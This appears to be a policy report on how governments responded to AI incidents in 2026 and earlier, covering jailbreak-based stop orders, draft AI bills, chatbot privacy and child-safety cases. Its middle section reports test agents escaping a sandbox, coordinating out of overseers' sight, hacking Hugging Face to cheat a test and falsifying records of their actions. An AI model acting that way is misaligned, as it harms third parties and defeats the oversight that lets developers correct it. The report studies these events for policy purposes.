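- Government testers would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
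- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often, which affects ordinary users doing everyday programming.

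Lutnick reserved the government's right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The second half of that sentence matters most for the standard of proof. Read literally, it would let the department switch the models off again because Anthropic had been slow to cooperate on some protocol, without any new evidence of danger. Breaking a voluntary commitment could therefore lead to a stop order. A court might not accept such a breach as a legal ground, but Anthropic would probably have to shut the models down first and sue afterwards.

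### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria, and Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
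|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak would significantly speed up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

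By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain because weaker models matched the results, and low on breadth because it unlocked only routine defensive work. The other two scores are harder to guess. If the scale had existed in June, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same four scores.

Someone still has to choose the severity score at which a government may stop a model, and under the draft the developer does much of the scoring. Anthropic promises to start work on a fix immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and its example is one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. That may be a sensible priority for a company, but a government that waited until then would be acting after the harm had begun.

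The Atlantic Council's proposal has a similar problem. It would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a widely used model. The finding would go to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The notice to Congress is a good idea. But officials couldn't make that finding until harm had begun, and the main reason to fear a very capable model is that the first attack could be catastrophic. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days.

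### Anthropic's own draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block dangerous AI models. The company confirmed to Reuters that the bill reflected its published proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

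The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order. The podcast host Rob Wiblin read the draft as making this very hard. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case explaining specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the department's experts. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

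Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough, because the draft describes an imminent risk as "present or impending". A danger that might arrive next year is arguably neither. Proportionality, which ordinarily weighs a measure's burdens against the harm it would prevent, would justify almost any measure against a 10% chance of losing everyone, so imminence and proportionality lead to opposite conclusions here.

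Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly answered the critics. Cimino wrote that courts can already act quickly on urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and that the draft aimed at something similar, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. To prevent abuse of the power to halt models, Cimino argued, judges should hold the government to a real test, but not one so strict that officials could never meet it. Cimino took the damage thresholds from California's law and said it was probably time to revisit them. The draft would also let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally.

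In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this answer at length and rejects most of it. He argues that an unsafe factory does a limited amount of damage, while a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. He therefore thinks the government should be able to take a model down before arguing its case, as it did with Fable, but through a formal procedure that a developer can quickly challenge in court.

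Mowshowitz seems right that the court hearing can come after the stop, at least when the stop is short. A judge who hears the case within days protects a company nearly as well as one who hears it beforehand, and the public is safer in the meantime. But even a few days' shutdown can do lasting harm to a business, and officials could threaten one to extract unrelated favours. Wiblin dislikes the draft but accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear this, because some members of the administration have been very hostile to the company. Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that the decision to act doesn't rest with one political appointee.

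The draft's power to stop a model would almost certainly not have allowed the June order. Commerce would have had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and its evidence was a report in which a model found flaws that weaker models could also find. The judge would then have considered whether a new classifier would be enough.

Yet the draft would probably not have prevented the June order either. It would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino said it did not replace export controls, which Commerce administers. A future Secretary who expected to lose in court could avoid the draft's demanding standard of proof by sending an is-informed letter under export controls, which set a lower one.

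### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Some members of Congress see the June order as a reason to write a law specifically for stopping AI models. When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, Lieu's office said Commerce had had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Their bill would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems.

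Three broader bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act requires the least evidence. Under its July version, a company that defied the Commerce Secretary's emergency order over an "imminent catastrophic risk" could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill text, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), sets nearly the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft, but leaves the decision to the Secretary.

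That difference might well have decided the outcome in June. The public evidence on Fable falls far short of showing an imminent catastrophe, so the FRONTIER Act, read honestly, would not have allowed the order. But a Secretary who was sure of the danger could have issued it anyway and left Anthropic to fight it afterwards. At least the order would have had to rest on a finding of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic could have disputed, rather than on a regulation about foreign spies.

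Outside such emergencies, the July bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, as the advocacy group ARI complained. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes: wider incident reporting, new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems, and more room for strict state laws. None of these changes concerns the standard for an emergency order. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

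Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations would do the testing. This would reverse the burden of proof, because the government could keep a model off the market without proving that it was dangerous.

Under MONITOR, the argument about Fable would have taken place before 9 June. The regulator might well have approved the model, because its safeguards had done well in testing. Amazon's report would then have raised the harder question of how much new evidence should undo an approval. The bill's power to block dangerous models would probably have covered a recall, but only if officials judged Fable dangerous rather than merely imperfect. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The main gain for a developer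 would be knowing in advance that it needed permission.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would most likely have allowed the order. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders and block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, a much lower threshold than imminent catastrophe. CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow.

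The draft would also have given officials better evidence, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any public or internal use. On 12 June, they could have tried Amazon's jailbreak on Fable and on older models, perhaps within hours, and told Lutnick whether it exposed anything new. If Anthropic's later tests were right, that might have ended the matter.

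The timetable is a problem, however. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards and the evaluators are among them, a Secretary could halt models during those 18 months with little more evidence than Lutnick had in June.

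## Accidents that brought no emergency order

The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 over a jailbreak that, as far as the public knows, had hurt nobody. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and no federal agency publicly ordered OpenAI to do anything. State officials took the strongest action in response, but it took them months.

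### What happened in July

The other company was Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how good several of its models were at hacking, and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, made contact with each other and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

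Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system whose owner the company could not identify. The system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's security staff received an alert three days later, on 19 July, linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

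Most of what outsiders know about the scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

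The researchers focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier warning signs or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR accepted no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the judgements about what the agents were doing, though the counts may be slightly low because the data missed some activity.

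On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken out of test environments and gained access to outside systems three times, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

### From "monitoring" to a lawsuit

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). As Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, members of Congress mostly used the incident to promote existing ideas. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited it when they introduced their AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Jay Obernolte said it showed why CAISI, the government's testing center, needed more resources. After Anthropic's disclosure, Lori Trahan called for hearings and for progress on the FRONTIER Act, which was already a month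 old when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

On 30 July, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the breach had prompted neither significant congressional oversight nor a comprehensive response from the executive branch.

The states acted next, and by 4 August 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a coalition of states, apparently the same one, also demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test "in a controlled and responsible way". The demand to stop testing was much like a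 stop order, except that OpenAI could legally ignore it.

On 10 August, House Democrats sent a letter with 29 signatures to OpenAI and one with 22 to Anthropic, though some members may have signed both. Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Democrats asked how the agents had escaped and called for hearings. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members also asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August, and that the company handed over only some of them, a week late. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.

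Alabama was the first state to publicly announce a formal investigation, 34 days after the disclosure. The official notice, Priest's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is dated 24 August. The state is examining whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke Alabama's consumer protection laws.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, began his own investigation on 9 September, 50 days after the disclosure. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he wanted a full timeline, internal communications, source code and an explanation of why the company kept testing after early signs of trouble.

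Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests go on. METR's assessment can't support that claim because the researchers didn't examine when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own account partly supports it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The company says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. So someone at OpenAI saw a warning sign weeks before the attack, but it isn't clear whether anyone with the authority to stop the July tests did.

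Hawley was investigating the breach, but it doesn't explain the timing of his letter very well. He wrote it two weeks after METR published its findings, which he cited, and one day after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic. He also used that resignation in the letter, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 10 September, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

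Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, where METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of such incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI does not appear to have published answers to Hawley's questions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further. He had sued OpenAI by 16 November, at most 118 days after the hack was disclosed, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). On 1 October he had revealed a subpoena to the company, part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, endangered the public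 and misled it about safety, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. His claims rest partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. If the allegation is true, California's investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that the company hadn't disclosed voluntarily.

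No criminal case had become public by early December. Somebody alerted the FBI, and OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecution would be difficult because American hacking law mainly punishes people who deliberately break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hawley has proposed letting prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents are capable of crimes and fails to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

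### When a report was due

Two frontier AI laws with incident-reporting duties, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, were in force in July, but it is doubtful that either covered this accident. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report in California, because the incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and the act excludes this kind of test. That may well be right, but the article omits the act's category for models that deceive their developer, which doesn't require injury. The exclusion applies only to tests that try to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking.

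METR found that agents altered the record of their actions because they believed an automated scorer would read it, which looks much like subverting monitoring. But the act also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that small-scale cheating on a test doesn't. No public ruling settles the question.

OpenAI seems to think the act doesn't go far enough. It has asked California to require that models in training or testing be monitored for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July breach triggered no disclosure rule.

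The EU's reporting duty applies to models on the market, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the main model in the Hugging Face breach had never been released. That argument doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI contrasted with a "pre-release" model. The contrast suggests that Sol was already available somewhere, though not necessarily in the EU. Even if it was available there, the Commission would have to decide whether the duty covers a test version with weaker safeguards.

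If the laws did apply, the due date depends on when the clock started. California allows 15 days from discovering the incident. The European code allows five from learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's timeline offers four possible starting points:

| Possible start of the clock | Due in California | Due under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Late May (counting from the 31st): a team sees forbidden internet access | 15 June | 5 June |
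| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 20 July | 10 July |
| 19 July: an alert flags unusual activity | 3 August | 24 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face | 4 August | 25 July |

For the attack on Hugging Face itself, the reporting period most naturally starts on 20 July, because OpenAI hadn't connected its models to the attack before then. On that reading, the company told the public before either deadline, although a blog post is not a formal report. If the reportable event in California was the falsified records, the period may have started later, when somebody at OpenAI first noticed them.

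If the 5 July incident inside OpenAI's own network had counted as a serious breach, a report to the EU would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. The report probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. The staff who handled the incident did not yet understand what the agents were doing, so they would have reported an outage and some exposed credentials. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers yet.

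It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed anything. California keeps incident reports confidential, and the report that the Commission has confirmed concerned a separate incident involving agents' use of a wiki. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that could mean anything from a formal filing to a phone call.

California may also have learned something from the summaries that large developers must regularly send it about catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If OpenAI assessed that risk after the breach, the state should have a summary by now, but the public can't read these summaries either.

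California requires a hacked company to reveal a data breach, as KQED notes, but has no comparable public disclosure rule for a company whose models did the hacking.

### Why July was different from June

In June the government acted three days after Anthropic released its models. No official has publicly explained why the government issued no similar order in July, so every explanation is partly guesswork.

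The best-supported explanation is that an order could not have undone the break-in and there was little left to stop. Hugging Face had contained the attack before anyone in Washington knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, according to OpenAI (2026). In June, by contrast, Fable was available to the public and Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw it, so an order could take it off the market.

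This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the evidence comes from OpenAI, so officials would have had to trust it or check it themselves. Second, OpenAI could have run similar tests with other models, which is why the states wanted the testing to stop. OpenAI's slowdown in development doesn't explain why the federal government did nothing in July, because the company announced it only in the week before Alabama opened its investigation.

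There is also evidence that officials lacked a suitable power, mostly in the laws they ended up using. Alabama and California used consumer protection and unfair competition law, which are mainly meant for dishonest businesses. Branch called for "clearly defined governmental authority to intervene" when an AI system poses a significant public risk, and several bills in Congress would create that authority. But the Commerce Department also lacked a suitable power in June, and it still acted, using an export law.

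That law fit the June case slightly better, because officials could at least argue that foreigners might exploit a jailbreak. In July the worry was that nobody was in control of the agents, which an export licence would not address. But the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. On the same reading of the law, the department could have disrupted OpenAI's work by requiring a licence before its foreign staff used the research model. The lack of a foreign-access question therefore explains why an order would have been awkward, but it doesn't show that officials considered one and decided against it.

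Hostility over Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon may have made the administration more likely to issue the June order, but there is little direct evidence for this. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own in late July and no emergency order followed, which suggests that hostility doesn't fully explain any harsher treatment of the company. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had reconciled with the Commerce Department a month earlier and promised to cooperate. OpenAI had also faced pressure in June, when the White House asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

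Self-disclosure could explain the lack of emergency orders, since both companies came forward and neither received one. OpenAI also published more than it had to, as the technology newsletter Platformer points out. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long, and no official has cited the company's candour as a reason for restraint. Officials would have good reason to go easy on companies that come forward, because developers will disclose less if they expect a stop order each time. METR's researchers had a similar worry and acknowledge that it affected some of their judgements in drafting the report. State officials were less forgiving, and California is now suing OpenAI, partly over what the company allegedly left out.

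## Harm to users as a trigger

Alabama and California had to stretch consumer law to cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Regulators usually have a firmer legal basis when an AI product harms members of the public, because privacy and online-safety laws exist to protect them. Even so, regulators have taken from a few days to almost a year to take their first action, and few of their cases have led to a lasting penalty.

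### The Italian block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that users might also have seen strangers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March, 10 days after the bug, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

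The Garante has a board of four, but its president issued the order alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI responded by cutting off ChatGPT for users in Italy.

The leak probably prompted the Garante to act, but the legal grounds for its order were different. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13. These problems had presumably existed since ChatGPT's launch the previous November, so they can't explain why the Garante acted in late March.

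The order gave no reason for its urgency either, as Antonio (2023), a contributor to an Italian mailing list, complained that weekend. He guessed the reason was the leak, which the Garante had mentioned in its press release. That seems right, though the Garante was already inclined to act against chatbots. Eight weeks earlier it had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, partly over risks to minors. It later fined Replika's owner €5 million, according to the Garante Privacy press release *AI*.

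OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante set nine conditions. Seven were due by the end of the month, including a public notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The other two were a plan for stronger age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media. On 28 April OpenAI said it had complied with the first seven, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day (ANSA, 2023), after a block of 29 days.

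OpenAI did not fully meet the Garante's demands. The regulator wanted a tool for correcting false statements about people, or for deleting their data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction, and offered an email address and a form. Its new age check relied on the date of birth a user typed in, so a child could pass it by entering a false one.

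### Two days for DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had just become popular around the world. On 28 January it sent questions to the two companies that run the service, because of a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *IA*. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law didn't apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone but registered users could still log in through the website, so it blocked the service with immediate effect.

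Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the grounds for Italy's action against the companies behind DeepSeek. Their privacy policy was only in English and did not properly explain the legal basis for using people's data. The companies also stored the data in China, had no representative in the EU, and had not answered the Garante's main questions. The Garante did not identify anyone who had suffered an injury.

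The DeepSeek case therefore involved risk more than harm. The chatbot's sudden popularity prompted the regulator's questions, and the companies' reply is the most likely trigger of the block. When companies tell a regulator that its law doesn't apply to them, they leave it little to negotiate about. A more cooperative answer would probably have delayed the block.

### The fine that a court annulled

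The Garante kept investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT came back. On 2 November 2024, 593 days after the bug, it decided to fine the company €15 million. It announced the fine that December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The leak was now also a legal ground, because the Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the breach. It also penalised the company over the information campaign. OpenAI had run newspaper advertisements without first agreeing on the content with the Garante, which objected strongly when it found out.

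The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction alone and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in one EU country answers chiefly to that country's authority for its business across the EU. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, and the court held that Italy should have handed over the case then. Other national authorities with open cases had done so. Ireland can still take up the allegations.

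The same rule helps explain why Italy could act so quickly. Until a foreign company has a recognised base in the EU, any national authority may have jurisdiction over it, so the fastest or strictest one can act before the others. Once the company has a base, the other authorities mostly have to wait for the lead authority, except for urgent temporary measures and purely local matters. A developer can therefore, to some extent, choose its main privacy regulator by choosing where to open an office.

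### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, people on X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok's account posted the results publicly on X, and many of the victims had never used Grok. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that just over half showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. Some of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

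Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, kept them away from people in the UK and removed them quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

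The European Commission followed on 26 January with an investigation under the Digital Services Act. It asked a similar question, whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same month, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI. Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain all acted before the Commission, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

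X changed its product before any of the investigations reached a decision. By 15 January it had told Ofcom that it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. It also announced that it would block such requests in places where the images are illegal, and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Pressure from regulators contributed to these changes, but X also faced a public outcry, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. The changes didn't fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

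The British case also exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services and pornography. A private exchange between one person and a chatbot usually falls outside all three categories. On 3 February Ofcom said it could investigate how images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation of X and xAI that day and could examine how the companies had developed Grok, so general privacy law applied more directly to the developer than the law written for online harm.

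Ofcom had warned that its investigation would take months. In October, it said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had complied with the Act, so after nine months it had not reached even a provisional decision. It had won some smaller changes by then. X had closed gaps in its age checks for pornography, and xAI, renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornography with the standalone Grok service.

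The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, before the Commission had decided whether X had broken the existing rules. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce what it has. For the EU, the Grok case mostly supports enforcing existing rules. The argument for new rules is stronger in Britain, where Ofcom had no power over part of the problem.

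### Teenagers and companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the service's developer, Character Technologies, arguing among other things that the product was defective. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

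The families sued before any American agency had publicly acted on the deaths. The Federal Trade Commission sent its compulsory questions to seven chatbot companies on 11 September 2025, 324 days after Garcia sued and 16 days after the Raines did. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone, so it didn't need evidence that a company had broken the law.

The Raine lawsuit is a plausible trigger for those questions, but so is a Reuters report from 14 August, 12 days earlier, that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Because the two events were so close together and concerned the same danger, the timing doesn't show whether the agency was responding to one or both.

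Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Adam Raine died. Raine's death therefore can't have prompted the bill, though it may well have helped it pass. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. It took effect the following January. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

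On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He worried that it could amount to a ban on children using any such product. Legislators who agreed about the harm still had to decide how much to restrict a popular product.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge declined, at that early stage, to accept Character Technologies' argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's words. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. Kentucky sued Character Technologies the same month, partly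 under its consumer protection law.

Italy's Garante also opened an investigation into Character.AI on 7 November 2024, 16 days after Garcia sued, and fined the company €158,000 in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. PYMNTS reported that the violations concerned age verification. The Garante may have been responding to the lawsuit, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because the regulator had been worried about children and chatbots since the Replika case.

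### Why the lags differ

Each lag in the table runs from the day the problem became public or, where that date is unclear, from the regulator's first contact with the company.

| Case | Starting point | Intervention | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Questions to the companies, 28 January 2025 | Block, 30 January 2025 | 2 days |
| Grok, UK | Ofcom's first contact with X, 5 January 2026 | Formal investigation, 12 January 2026 | 7 days |
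| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | Block, 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
| Character.AI, United States | Garcia's lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | FTC questions, 11 September 2025 | 324 days |
| Character.AI, California | Garcia's lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Companion chatbot law, 13 October 2025 | 356 days |

The severity of the harm does not explain how quickly governments acted, since the slowest action came after a child died and the fastest came when no one was known to have been injured.

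How easily regulators can apply existing law to chatbots explains more about when they act. Chatbots have to process personal data, so the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could nearly always find a GDPR violation when it investigated one. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. To punish a chatbot company, the FTC would normally have to show that the company had acted deceptively or unfairly, which is harder to prove than a missing privacy policy.

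The number of people who had to agree affected how fast governments acted here too. The Garante's president could block ChatGPT by himself. California's companion chatbot law had to pass the whole legislature, and it was quick for a measure that needed that much agreement.

Ofcom took a week to act and American agencies took most of a year, probably because the Grok images were easier to see. They were on a public website, where researchers could count them and any official could look at them. The teenagers' conversations were private, so their parents found them only afterwards, and officials mainly learned of them from lawsuits. The harm is also plain from an image of an undressed child, whereas even with the transcripts it is difficult to show how far a chatbot contributed to a suicide, which may have many causes.

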